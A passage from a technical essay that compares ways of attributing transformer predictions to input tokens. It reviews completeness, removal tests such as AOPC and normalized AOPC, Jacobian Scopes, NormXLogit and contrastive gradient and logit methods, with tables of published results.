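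Xu traced the effect to the model's two most probable tokens. After 8 or 32 tokens of web text, the bottom band held 18% to 28% of the squared length of the difference between their unembedding vectors, although it contains only 5% of the directions. Most of this share is common to frequent words, and a smaller part is specific to the two tokens. Between 85% and 99% of the extra prediction change either moved probability from one of the two tokens to the other or changed their combined probability.

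To check this explanation, Xu divided the logits by a temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the prediction change was 3.6 to 10.4 times that of random changes. At a temperature of 8, which gives many tokens similar probabilities, it was only 0.09 to 0.30 times that of random changes.

The results behind these averages differ widely between texts. The total prediction change exceeded that of random changes in only 47% to 68% of texts, and the median text had almost no extra loss. The directions that move the logits most remain important, since removing the top band raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom one in nine of the ten models. Xu changed whole hidden states and did not score input tokens.

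Still, the results suggest how a token could decide a prediction yet rank low. If its contribution has a small norm and lies in the bottom band, it gets a low size score, and the covariance-based variant shrinks that score further. The contrastive score between the two leading candidates counts the contribution in full, because it uses exactly the difference between their unembedding vectors.

A norm can also overstate the effect on the logits. In the two Qwen models, the gain of a few dimensions is close to zero, so folding it leaves directions that hardly affect the logits. In Qwen3 8B, two of these directions made up 43% of the squared length of the bottom-band change, and a norm computed after folding would count them in full.

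### What completeness is worth

Completeness is the main formal argument for preferring the inner-product and class-specific scores to norms. Atad and colleagues rely on it when they interpret inner-product scores as contributions. But completeness is easy to achieve, even for scores that explain nothing, such as those that give each of L tokens an equal share of the logit or give the first token all of it.

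A complete score lets us check the computation, because the total will be wrong if we miss a component. It also gives each token a share of the total, but how meaningful that share is depends on what the total measures. Shifting the unembedding vectors changed the logit of class 1 from 6 to 1, so a token's percentage of that logit means little. Log odds don't have this problem, because they are zero when two classes are equally likely. But percentages of log odds can still look strange. Token B contributes 4 to a total of 2, or 200%.

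People often also want to learn from an attribution what the model would do if the input were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that completeness can't guarantee this, even combined with linearity. They define completeness relative to a baseline, such as a blank image or the average training example. The attributions must add up to the model's output for the actual input minus its average output for the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

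The user in their theorem wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value, with the other features fixed. For example, would a higher income raise or lower an applicant's predicted risk of default? The user has two candidate answers and chooses between them using only the attributions. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of choosing correctly under each answer, in the worst case over all models that fit it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

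specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing by coin flip, fair or biased, without using the attributions achieves equality. Complete and linear attributions therefore can't guarantee better results than guessing.

If a model has a single feature, completeness alone requires the attribution to be f(x) − f(baseline). Suppose the feature is 1, the baseline is 0, and f(1) = 2. If f(0) = 5, the attribution is −3, even if the output rises steeply as the feature increases from 1. We can therefore produce any attribution by changing f(0), without changing the behaviour near 1 that the user asked about. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

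The proof requires some of the baseline to lie outside the range the user asks about, and features must be continuous or take more than a few distinct values. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

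A worst-case result could still be harmless in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. For a simple family of polynomials with one random coefficient, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagreed with the actual slope more than a quarter of the time. They then trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all tests. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of the experiments involved language models.

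The theorem does not automatically cover scores from the frozen linear map. With biases, class-specific scores add up to the logit minus a bias term that depends on the input, not to a difference from a baseline. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives x − 1 and x is 3, so its output is 2. Under the frozen map, x contributes 3 and the bias contributes −1. With a baseline of x = 0, where the output is 0, an attribution that is complete in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense would give x a score of 2. Dividing the contribution by the input gives 3/3 = 1, which is the neuron's slope at that point. In a network made only of linear maps and ReLUs, the frozen map always has the correct slope, except at points where a ReLU switches on or off. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that one can tell from the slope whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes, so the impossibility result can't hold for these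 scores in such networks.

Transformers lose this advantage, because freezing the attention weights and normalization scales generally changes the slope. In models without biases, the class-specific scores add up to a difference from a baseline, because all-zero embeddings produce logits of zero. Whether the scores in these models also meet the theorem's other conditions seems to be an open question.

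The theorem doesn't contradict a score used only to divide up a logit. In the worked example, token B's contribution vector adds 2 to the logit of class 1, whatever the model would do with other inputs. But completeness doesn't support the separate claim that replacing B with another word would lower the logit by 2.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about other inputs by running the model on them. In one of their calculations, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect whether a model responded to small changes in ten pixels, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity. The equivalent for a token is to remove it from the text and run the model again.

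## What happens when the highest-scored tokens are removed

A removal test evaluates a whole ranking of tokens. Researchers hide the highest-scored token, run the model again and record how much the output changes. They then hide the second token as well, and continue down the ranking. If the ranking is good, the output changes a lot after only the first few tokens are hidden. Hiding a token can mean deleting it, replacing it with a mask token, or setting its embedding to zeros.

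The usual summary is the average change over all steps, which the literature calls the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = (1/N) Σ_i [f(x) − f(x without its i highest-scored tokens)]

N is the number of tokens and f is the output the researchers measure. Many researchers stop after removing 20% or 30% of the tokens. This version of the test measures comprehensiveness. A companion test measures sufficiency by keeping only the highest-scored tokens and hiding the rest, so a smaller change in f is better.

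### Two yardsticks

Researchers define f in different ways, and the choice can affect which score performs best. Some use the probability of the predicted class or word. Others use the mean squared difference between the entries of the final hidden state y before and after the removal.

In the worked example, we assume that hiding a token subtracts its contribution vector from y and leaves the other contributions unchanged. Each score then gives an order of removal, and we can track both measures over the first two removals. The probability of class 1 starts at 0.881.

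| Score | Order of removal | Squared change in y after one and two steps | Probability of class 1 after one and two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of c_j | A, B, C | 16, 20 | 0.881, 0.119 |
| Norm of T_j | C, B, A | 2, 2 | 0.982, 0.500 |
| Inner product | A, C, B | 16, 26 | 0.881, 0.982 |
| Class 1 | A, B, C | 16, 20 | 0.881, 0.119 |
| Class 1 against class 2 | B, A, C | 4, 20 | 0.119, 0.119 |

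The inner-product score is the best of the five when measured by the change in y, but the worst when measured by the probability, because hiding its two top tokens leaves the model more confident than before. The contrastive score is the best by probability, but hiding its top tokens changes the hidden state slowly at first.

The inner product does well on the hidden-state test because the test measures nearly the same thing as the score, without using any information about classes. In the frozen linear map, hiding a group of tokens changes y by the sum of their contributions, so the squared change is the squared length of that sum. As we saw earlier, the inner-product score is the Shapley value of exactly this quantity. That doesn't guarantee the best order of removal for every text, and in the real model hiding a token also changes the attention weights and the other frozen values.

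### The three scores on one decomposition

Atad and colleagues hid up to 30% of the tokens and measured the area under the curve of changes. They compared their scores with eight older ones. Each older score used one of four kinds of per-layer table, which held either attention weights or one of three kinds of norm, and merged the layers by either multiplying the tables, as attention rollout does, or averaging them.

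The first test used DeiT, an image classifier whose tokens are small squares of the picture, on ImageNet photographs. It measured how much the final hidden state of the classification token changed when the highest-scored tokens were removed. On DeiT-Base, the change was 0.82 for the inner-product score, 0.66 for the norm of the token block, and below 0.6 for every older method. On BERT, with film reviews of 128 tokens, it was 0.158 for the inner product, 0.101 for the block norm, and below 0.09 for the rest. The methods ranked in the same order on the smaller DeiT and on RoBERTa.

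Two newer models that the researchers had trained to classify film reviews also fit the pattern:

| Model | Inner product | Block norm | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Base | 0.112 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.024 |

The inner product does much better than the block norm. The difference could come from the token's embedding, the direction of y, or both, since the inner product includes them and the block norm does not. Testing ‖T_j x_j‖, which includes the embedding but not the direction of y, would separate the two effects. These figures all measure change in the hidden state, so they give no reason to prefer the inner product for explaining why a model chose one class.

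Atad and colleagues tested the class-specific score only on Pythia-1B, Pico-570M and Phi-1.5, which predict the next word. They ran these tests on Wikipedia passages and used both measures. For the second, they took the absolute difference in the probability of the word the model had originally predicted.

| Model and yardstick | Block norm | Inner product | Class-specific | Averaged attention | Averaged norms | Attention rollout |
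|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, hidden state | 3.708 | 3.603 | 3.683 | 3.483 | 3.708 | 0.306 |
| Pythia, probability | 0.147 | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.044 |
| Pico, hidden state | 0.222 | 0.223 | 0.220 | 0.211 | 0.222 | 0.030 |
| Pico, probability | 0.129 | 0.128 | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.019 |
| Phi, hidden state | 0.892 | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.934 | 0.079 |
| Phi, probability | 0.141 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.144 | 0.028 |

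The averaged norms in the table follow Kobayashi and colleagues' 2021 definition, which includes the residual connection and LayerNorm but not the feed-forward block. Averaging them over heads and layers ignores most of what the full decomposition is designed to capture, yet the average ties with all three scores on Pythia and Pico and slightly beats them on Phi. The figures have no margins of error, so differences in the third decimal place aren't enough to rank the scores.

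Atad and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict the next word depend mostly on nearby words, which would make the test less informative. If the last few tokens matter most, they will be hidden early under any method that ranks them near the top, and all such methods will get nearly the same result. Rollout's poor figures fit this explanation, because each position in these models can use only earlier ones, so multiplying the tables layer by layer shifts weight towards the start of the text.

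The type of model probably isn't the cause. Gemma 3 270M also processes text from left to right, but the inner product did clearly better than the other methods once the model had learned to classify reviews. Words that decide a review's sentiment can appear anywhere in it, so a good ranking can identify more tokens that matter.

The way this experiment measured probability also doesn't match the class-specific score, which ranks tokens that lower the predicted word's logit last. The experiment used the absolute difference in probability, which counts a rise as much as a fall, so methods that hide those tokens early also score well. The only experiment that compares all three scores therefore doesn't establish how they rank against each other.

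### Scores that do not name a target

A different study compared directions on a yardstick that does depend on the target. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, first posted a version in January 2026 and later revised it. They start from the ordinary Jacobian J_t of the output vector with respect to the embedding of token t, without freezing anything. For a chosen direction v, the score of the token is

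‖vᵀ J_t‖

which is the largest shift along v that a small change of fixed size in the embedding could cause. One backward pass gives the scores of all tokens. The three versions differ only in v:

- Semantic Scope uses the unembedding vector of the target word.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small step changes the model's probabilities most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself.

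To find the direction for Fisher Scope, Liu and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix

F = Wᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) W

where the rows of W are the unembedding vectors and p lists the probabilities of all words. A small step δ in y changes the probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about ½ δᵀFδ, so the leading eigenvector of F is the most sensitive direction. Using more eigenvectors hardly helped. With 256 of them, the result on Llama 3.2 1B improved only marginally and the number of backward passes rose 256-fold.

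They tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, two each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. The first dataset was LAMBADA, which contains story passages whose last word readers can guess only from the wider context. The second was German sentences from TED talks with English translations, and the target was the last word of the translation. For 1,000 passages from each dataset, they replaced the embeddings of the highest-scored 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how much the correct word's log-probability fell. Each cell below gives the result for LAMBADA and then for translation, and larger falls are better.

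| Model | Random | Input × gradient | Semantic Scope | Fisher Scope | Temperature Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.26 / 0.30 | 1.28 / 1.04 | 1.30 / 1.06 | 1.32 / 1.08 | 1.32 / 1.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.23 / 0.19 | 1.12 / 0.77 | 1.16 / 0.78 | 1.17 / 0.80 | 1.17 / 0.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.35 / 0.25 | 1.72 / 1.35 | 1.68 / 1.24 | 1.77 / 1.38 | 1.86 / 1.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.29 / 0.20 | 1.39 / 1.11 | 1.34 / 1.01 | 1.41 / 1.15 | 1.55 / 1.20 |
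| Gemma 3 1B | 0.42 / 0.41 | 1.56 / 1.36 | 1.64 / 1.30 | 1.67 / 1.39 | 1.66 / 1.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 / 0.18 | 1.70 / 1.17 | 1.78 / 1.06 | 1.81 / 1.20 | 1.78 / 0.99 |

Fisher Scope has a higher average than Semantic Scope in all twelve cases, by between 0.01 and 0.14, even though the test measures the probability of one particular word and Semantic Scope uses that word to score tokens. Temperature Scope's average is higher than Semantic Scope's in eight cases, equal in one and lower in three. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that change the whole distribution are also the ones its likely words depend on most.

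I think the formula for F suggests a more specific explanation. F is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors when each word counts according to its probability. If only two words are likely, it reduces to

F = p_1 p_2 (w_1 − w_2)(w_1 − w_2)ᵀ

and its only sensitive direction is w_1 − w_2, the direction of the contrastive score. Fisher Scope doesn't need anyone to name a target and a foil because the model's own probabilities pick them out.

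Semantic Scope, by contrast, uses the target word's raw logit and ignores the alternatives, while the experiment measures log-probability. With two likely words, the gradient of log-probability given earlier, w_k − Σ_m p_m w_m, also points along w_1 − w_2, so a scope that started from it would rank the tokens exactly as Fisher Scope does. The experiment may therefore show that ignoring the alternatives makes the ranking worse, and provide little evidence about whether naming a target does.

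Temperature Scope's results are weak evidence about the inner-product score, even though both methods use the direction of y. Liu and colleagues treat the length of y as the model's confidence because, if the relative sizes of the logits stay fixed, a longer y always means a more concentrated prediction, with lower entropy. Their score is the gradient of that length. With a final RMSNorm and equal gains, the length is practically constant, so every token's score is practically zero. Folding the gains into the unembedding would make the scores practically zero in any model that ends with RMSNorm, so Temperature Scope depends entirely on differences between the gains. The inner-product score doesn't vanish in this way, because the frozen map holds the normalization scale fixed.

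None of the scopes measures a token's contribution, because they leave out the embedding, as the block norm does, and their scores are norms, which have no sign. If we apply Fisher Scope to the frozen map of the worked example, the direction is (0, 1) and the scores are 1 for A, 2 for B and 2.24 for C. Token C comes first, although its contribution lowers the odds of the predicted class, and A gets a positive score, although its contribution doesn't affect those odds. Liu and colleagues' version of input × gradient is also unsigned, because they take the norm of the entry-by-entry product.

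Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that their scopes significantly beat established methods in 10 of 12 cases. For each case, they took the scope with the best average and the best older method and compared the two passage by passage. They picked both from the same passages that they used for the comparison, which favours the scopes because there were three of them and only two serious older methods, input × gradient and integrated gradients. The bias is probably modest, since Fisher Scope alone has a better average than both older methods in 11 cases. The average advantage in the ten wins was also small, between 0.03 and 0.16, while most methods beat random removal by around 1.

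### Scores that use the classifier

Earlier work on text classifiers points instead towards class-specific scores. In 2023, Modarressi and colleagues built DecompX partly to avoid using norms as the final step. After the last layer, they also pass each token's vector through the classifier on top of BERT, which gives a signed score for each token and class. They report that DecompX consistently beat gradient-based methods and earlier vector-based methods, including GlobEnc and ALTI, and that the new parts of the method contributed to its accuracy. But GlobEnc and ALTI also omit the feed-forward block and rely on rollout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classifier.

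Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, put a norm and a logit side by side and then multiplied them. For token i, their score is

‖x_i‖ × (logit of the predicted class at position i)

The norm is the length of the token's input embedding. The logit comes from applying the model's classifier to the final hidden state at position i, although the model normally applies it only at the classification token or the last token. Neither factor involves a contribution vector. The norm does not depend on the rest of the text, and the logit reflects the information stored at position i, whether or not that information reached the output position.

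Abbasi and colleagues give two reasons why this might still work. Longer embeddings tend to belong to rarer and more informative words, and residual connections preserve much of a token's identity in the hidden state at its position, up to the last layer. The method needs only one forward pass. For BERT with 512 tokens, it took 0.36 seconds per text, compared with 1.79 for integrated gradients and 2.36 for DecompX.

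They tested it on three classification tasks: SST-2 and MNLI, which were also used to test GlobEnc, and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They also used STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are. They hid 10% to 90% of the tokens and averaged the results. For classification, the entries below show how much the predicted class's probability fell, so higher is better. For similarity, they show the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings, so lower is better.

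| Task and model | Random | Best gradient method | Norm alone | Logit alone | Norm × logit | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, Llama 2 | 0.256 | 0.236 | 0.299 | 0.341 | 0.341 | – |
| SST-2, DeBERTa | 0.266 | 0.346 | 0.360 | 0.377 | 0.386 | – |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.245 | 0.367 | 0.311 | 0.364 | 0.423 | 0.574 |
| MNLI, Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.448 | 0.420 | 0.518 | 0.519 | – |
| MNLI, DeBERTa | 0.445 | 0.571 | 0.473 | 0.548 | 0.566 | – |
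| MNLI, BERT | 0.361 | 0.466 | 0.393 | 0.566 | 0.556 | 0.585 |
| QNLI, Llama 2 | 0.284 | 0.353 | 0.272 | 0.378 | 0.363 | – |
| QNLI, DeBERTa | 0.306 | 0.382 | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.474 | – |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.273 | 0.364 | 0.304 | 0.394 | 0.402 | 0.460 |
| STS-B, Llama 2 | 0.283 | 0.237 | 0.251 | 0.167 | 0.233 | – |
| STS-B, DeBERTa | 0.430 | 0.214 | 0.199 | 0.423 | 0.320 | – |
| STS-B, BERT | 0.457 | 0.358 | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.281 | 0.336 |

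In all nine classification settings, the logit alone beats the norm alone, often by a wide margin. In two of them, both with Llama 2, the norm does no better than random order. Multiplying the two scores does better than the logit alone in six settings, equally well in one and worse in two. On BERT, DecompX beats all the other methods in every classification task. These results favour scores that refer to the class, at least when the test measures the probability of that class.

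The results are less consistent on the similarity task. On DeBERTa, the norm alone is the best method, and the logit is only slightly better than random order. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the sentence pairs often begin alike and differ in a rarer word near the end, which a norm would pick out. Because the model predicts a number rather than a class on this task, they replaced the logit with the distance between the number at position i and the model's answer. Taken literally, this gives the highest scores to the tokens that disagree most with the answer, which seems to conflict with the idea that important tokens resemble the classification token.

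On this task, DecompX's token scores were the norms of its decomposed vectors, because there was no classification head. These scores did worse than even the norms of the input embeddings. The result can't be attributed to the use of norms alone, because the task changed along with the score. A model that predicts similarity also has a final layer that turns a vector into a number, and passing the decomposed vectors through that layer would have given a fairer comparison.

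The product of norm and logit did worse in the companion test, where only the top tokens stay visible. With BERT on MNLI, the predicted class's probability fell by 0.381, more than the 0.362 it fell when the visible tokens were random. On QNLI, it fell by 0.265 with the top tokens and 0.272 with random ones. Abbasi and colleagues explain that a token can be necessary in its context without being sufficient outside it. This is true, but the same difficulty applies to DecompX, and its drops were only 0.157 on MNLI and 0.109 on QNLI. A likelier reason is that the logit at a position reflects information from other tokens, which is lost when those tokens are removed.

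Abbasi and colleagues' last experiment used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one word determines the correct grammatical form of another. In "The pedestrian has forgotten Grace", for example, "pedestrian" determines that the verb is "has" rather than "have". They hid the verb (or the noun or pronoun, in other pairs) from RoBERTa and scored the remaining words layer by layer. In almost every layer, their method gave the deciding word a larger share of the total score than GlobEnc, ALTI and a third method did. In the later layers, the deciding word agreed more with the logit of the correct form and less with the logit of the wrong form.

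Scoring each position by its logit for "plural" found the deciding word better than any other method tested, with an average precision of 0.50 at layer 7. (If a sentence has one deciding word, average precision is 1 divided by that word's rank.) The norm of the embeddings alone reached 0.35. The word "plural" was not a candidate for the gap, and RoBERTa was never going to predict it there, so this logit can't measure what caused the prediction. The result shows that a noun's hidden state encodes its grammatical number, but a position could encode number just as clearly if the model ignored it when choosing the verb.

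Removing what classes have in common may also help. Han, Lee and Lee (2025) argue in *Contrast-CAT* that hidden states contain many features irrelevant to the class being explained. At each layer, they subtract the hidden state of a reference text that the model scores below 0.001 for that class. They multiply the difference by the gradient of the class's score, weight it by attention, and sum the results across layers. In tests with BERT on four sets of reviews, the average fall in probability after removing the highest-scored tokens was 1.30 times that of the best competing method.

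Han and colleagues gave their method an advantage in this test. They computed up to 30 maps per text, hid the top tokens of each map to see how far the probability fell, and kept only the maps that did well. They then evaluated the average of those maps in the same way. They also compared different kinds of reference text. References from another class worked best, random ones came next, and references from the same class worked worst. This ranking is harder to explain by selection, provided they filtered every version in the same way. The comparison is between texts rather than unembedding vectors, but it agrees with the results for Fisher Scope that a score improves when it cancels what the alternatives share.

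### What a removal does to the model

All of these tests use the model's output on a damaged text as evidence about the intact one. A review in which 90% of the words are mask tokens is unlike anything in BERT's training data, and an embedding of zeros doesn't correspond to any word. Some of the change in output may therefore come from the unusual input rather than the loss of a particular word. Comparing with random removal helps because it damages the text to the same extent, but removing some tokens may be more disruptive than removing others for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

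Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space at the end of a text, to check how much their choice of filler mattered. One of the three scopes again had or shared the best average in every case, and the order of methods on Llama and Qwen was largely the same. The filler mattered a great deal on Gemma. With zeros, the scopes' only significant loss was on translation with Gemma 3 4B, where integrated gradients scored 1.34 and Fisher Scope 1.20. With padding, they scored 0.42 and 0.46. For Gemma 3 1B on LAMBADA, the scores of all methods except random removal ranged from 0.69 to 1.67 with zeros but were 0.80 or 0.81 with padding, so the earlier differences came from how that model responds to zeros.

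Redundant words cause another difficulty. Abbasi and colleagues give the example "The movie is mediocre, maybe even bad". Hiding "mediocre" or "bad" alone may leave the prediction unchanged because the other word still supports it. A removal test would then show almost no effect at the first step, even if the ranking correctly put both words at the top.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses two linear models to show how this affects comparisons between models. Each takes four inputs, all equal to 1. The first model multiplies them by 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second by 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models output 1, and each input's true contribution is its weight. If we remove the first model's inputs in order from largest weight to smallest, its output falls by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which averages 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, which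 averages 0.90. Both rankings are perfect, and the second gets a better result only because its model relies on fewer inputs.

The way a model combines its inputs matters too. Edin and colleagues compared a model that needs either of two inputs with one that needs both:

| Model | Best possible AOPC | Lowest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × (x_1 or x_2) + 0.3 × (x_3 or x_4) | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| 0.7 × (x_1 and x_2) + 0.3 × (x_3 and x_4) | 0.925 | 0.65 |

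Removing tokens in the worst order for the second model gives a higher figure than removing them in the best order for the first. Trained language models differ in the same way. On one dataset, the best possible result averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a result of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared such figures across models.

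Their remedy is to rescale each result so that 0 is the lowest value any order of removal could give for that model and text, and 1 is the highest:

(AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Finding the two limits exactly requires trying every removal order, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, a beam search builds the order one token at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates. Rescaling changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations.

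By this argument, we can't conclude from 0.82 on DeiT and 0.158 on BERT that the inner-product score works better on images. Comparing two scores on one model is safer, because for a single text the rescaling is the same for every score and can't reverse their order. It could still reverse the order of their averages over many texts, because texts with a narrow range between the limits count for more.

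Hidden-state change also depends on the scale of the model's internal numbers, and rescaling the results doesn't solve this. Atad and colleagues found that hiding tokens changed the hidden state about 17 times as much in Pythia as in Pico, while the probabilities changed by similar amounts. Scale can also differ between dimensions of one model. In the worked example, removing A, B or C changes y by a squared distance of 16, 4 or 2. In the equivalent version of the model with the second dimension multiplied by 10, the distances are 16, 400 and 101. B is now the best token to remove first, so a score that ranks A first no longer looks right.

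## Whether the scores find the words that determine the answer

Another kind of test avoids the damage that removing words does to the text. It uses sentences in which one known word determines the correct answer. In "A report about the Impressionists has", the verb is "has" rather than "have" because "report" is singular. If the model gets the verb right, a good score should rank "report" above the other words, including "Impressionists", which is plural and closer to the verb.

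The usual measure is the reciprocal rank of the cue word, averaged over many sentences. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the cue word ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. In the worked example, token B is the only one that favours class 1 over class 2, so we can treat it as the cue. Its reciprocal rank is 1 under the contrastive score, 1/2 under both norms and the class 1 score, and 1/3 under the inner product. For trained models, the studies below each test something close to one or two of these scores.

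### Adding a foil to gradients

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), Yin and Neubig ran this test on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). Their sentences came from BLiMP, which the NormXLogit grammar test also used, and covered five kinds of grammatical rule. A parser picked out the cue words. The cue for a verb is its subject, and the cue for a pronoun is the noun it refers to. When "mouse" follows "this", the cue for "mouse" is "this".

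They scored tokens in three ways. Gradient norm adds up the absolute values in the gradient of the correct word's output with respect to a token's embedding. Gradient × input takes the inner product of that gradient with the embedding. Erasure sets the embedding to zero and measures how far the output falls. They computed each score once for the correct word's output alone and once for the difference between the outputs for the correct word and the ungrammatical one.

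On the frozen linear map, the gradient of the logit of class k with respect to x_j is T_jᵀ w_k, so gradient × input would be exactly the class-specific score, and gradient × input with a foil would be the contrastive score. Yin and Neubig used the ordinary gradient, which also includes effects through the attention weights, so the scores they tested are similar but not identical to these two. They did not test contribution norms or the inner product with y.

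| Method | GPT-2, correct word only | GPT-2, with foil | GPT-Neo, correct word only | GPT-Neo, with foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The entries are average reciprocal ranks. Random scores reached 0.58 and 0.59 because many of the sentences are very short. In "This goose isn't bothering Edward", for example, only two words come before the verb. Without a foil, the gradient methods did no better than chance. The foil improved every method slightly.

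These averages hide larger changes in both directions. For gradient × input on GPT-2, adding the foil raised the figure from 0.47 to 0.79 when the cue determined a pronoun's gender, but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.60 when the cue was "this" or "these" directly before a noun. The 0.98 is probably high largely because of the cue's position, since scores for a single target tend to favour the last token whatever it is. When an adjective came between the cue and the noun, as in "those lucky guys", the figure was 0.35 without the foil and 0.48 with it. Across the sets of sentences, the foil tended to improve the figure for GPT-2 more when the cue was further away, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.84 for the three methods. In GPT-Neo the relationship was weaker, and for erasure it was reversed.

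Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability. This test doesn't assume that the model used any particular word. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. For erasure, the contrastive version raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%. GPT-2 gave the wrong word the higher probability in half of the sentences, and on those the students' accuracy stayed close to 50% even with contrastive explanations.

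A third experiment addresses how to choose a foil from a large vocabulary. For each of 80 target words, Yin and Neubig computed contrastive scores against 10,000 foils and grouped foils with similar scores. For the target "black", one group consisted mostly of colours and another mostly of nationalities and places. The evidence for the target thus seems to be similar across foils of the same kind, so picking the right kind of foil may matter more than picking the exact word.

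### Tracking logits back to the input

In 2023, Ferrando and colleagues kept the foil but replaced gradients with the two logit-based methods described earlier, ALTI-Logit and Logit. Logit skips ALTI-Logit's tracing and credits each hidden state to the token at its position.

With a foil, both methods divide up the difference between two logits. In the sentence about the Impressionists, suppose that in one layer the hidden state at "report" adds 2 to the lead of "has" over "have", while the one at "Impressionists" subtracts 1. Logit credits "report" with 2. If ALTI traces three quarters of the first hidden state and one fifth of the second to "report", ALTI-Logit credits it with

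2 × ¾ − 1 × ⅕ = 1.3

On the real sentence, ALTI-Logit showed that GPT-2 Small relied on "report". The two gradient methods and erasure missed this, and their results differed from one another.

The full test used nine sets from BLiMP and two further sources. One contains longer sentences in which nouns of the opposite number compete with the subject. The other contains sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the answer is the name that has appeared only once. These are the reciprocal ranks for GPT-2 XL, averaged where a row covers several sets:

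| What the cue determines | Random | Gradient × input | Gradient norm | Erasure | Logit | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Noun after "this" or "these" | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Person or thing after a passive verb | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| "Often" or "ever" after "even" | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
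| Verb, short sentences | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Verb, long sentences | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Name | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every method in the table uses the foil, so the columns differ only in how each method calculates a token's effect. Averaged over the nine BLiMP sets, Logit reached 0.72 and ALTI-Logit 0.70, compared with 0.63 for erasure and about 0.51 for gradient × input. Most of the gain on these sets therefore comes from decomposing the logit, and the tracing adds nothing on average.

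Tracing helps when the cue is far away, as in the long sentences, where the subject is 8 to 16 tokens from the verb. It makes the results worse for nouns after "this" or "these", probably because the hidden state at "this" also contains information from earlier words. ALTI-Logit then attributes part of the noun's grammatical number to those words, although only "this" supplied it.

The comparison with gradient × input needs some caution because two papers disagree about how well the contrastive version performs. On the same nine sets, Yin and Neubig's figures for it average 0.61, well above the 0.51 for their random scores, while Ferrando and colleagues found it no better than random. Both papers describe a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

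Ferrando and colleagues' translation experiment comes closest to testing all three ideas side by side. They trained a German–English model in the same way as Kobayashi and colleagues and tried to find the German word behind each English word the model was about to write. Human annotators had already paired the words in 508 sentences. The alignment error, in the best layer for each method, was:

| Score for each German word | Error |
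|---|---|
| Attention weight | 48.6 |
| Norm of its vector | 41.4 |
| Distance between its vector and the attention block's output | 38.8 |
| Its addition to the English word's logit | 26.0 |

The distance is closely related to the inner-product score, so here size did worst of the three, agreement with the output did slightly better, and effect on one class did much better. The test used no foil and covered single attention blocks, not contributions carried through the whole model. It also favored the class-specific score, because only that score is given the English word to explain, but such a score is meant to use that information.

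### Zeroing a token's value vector

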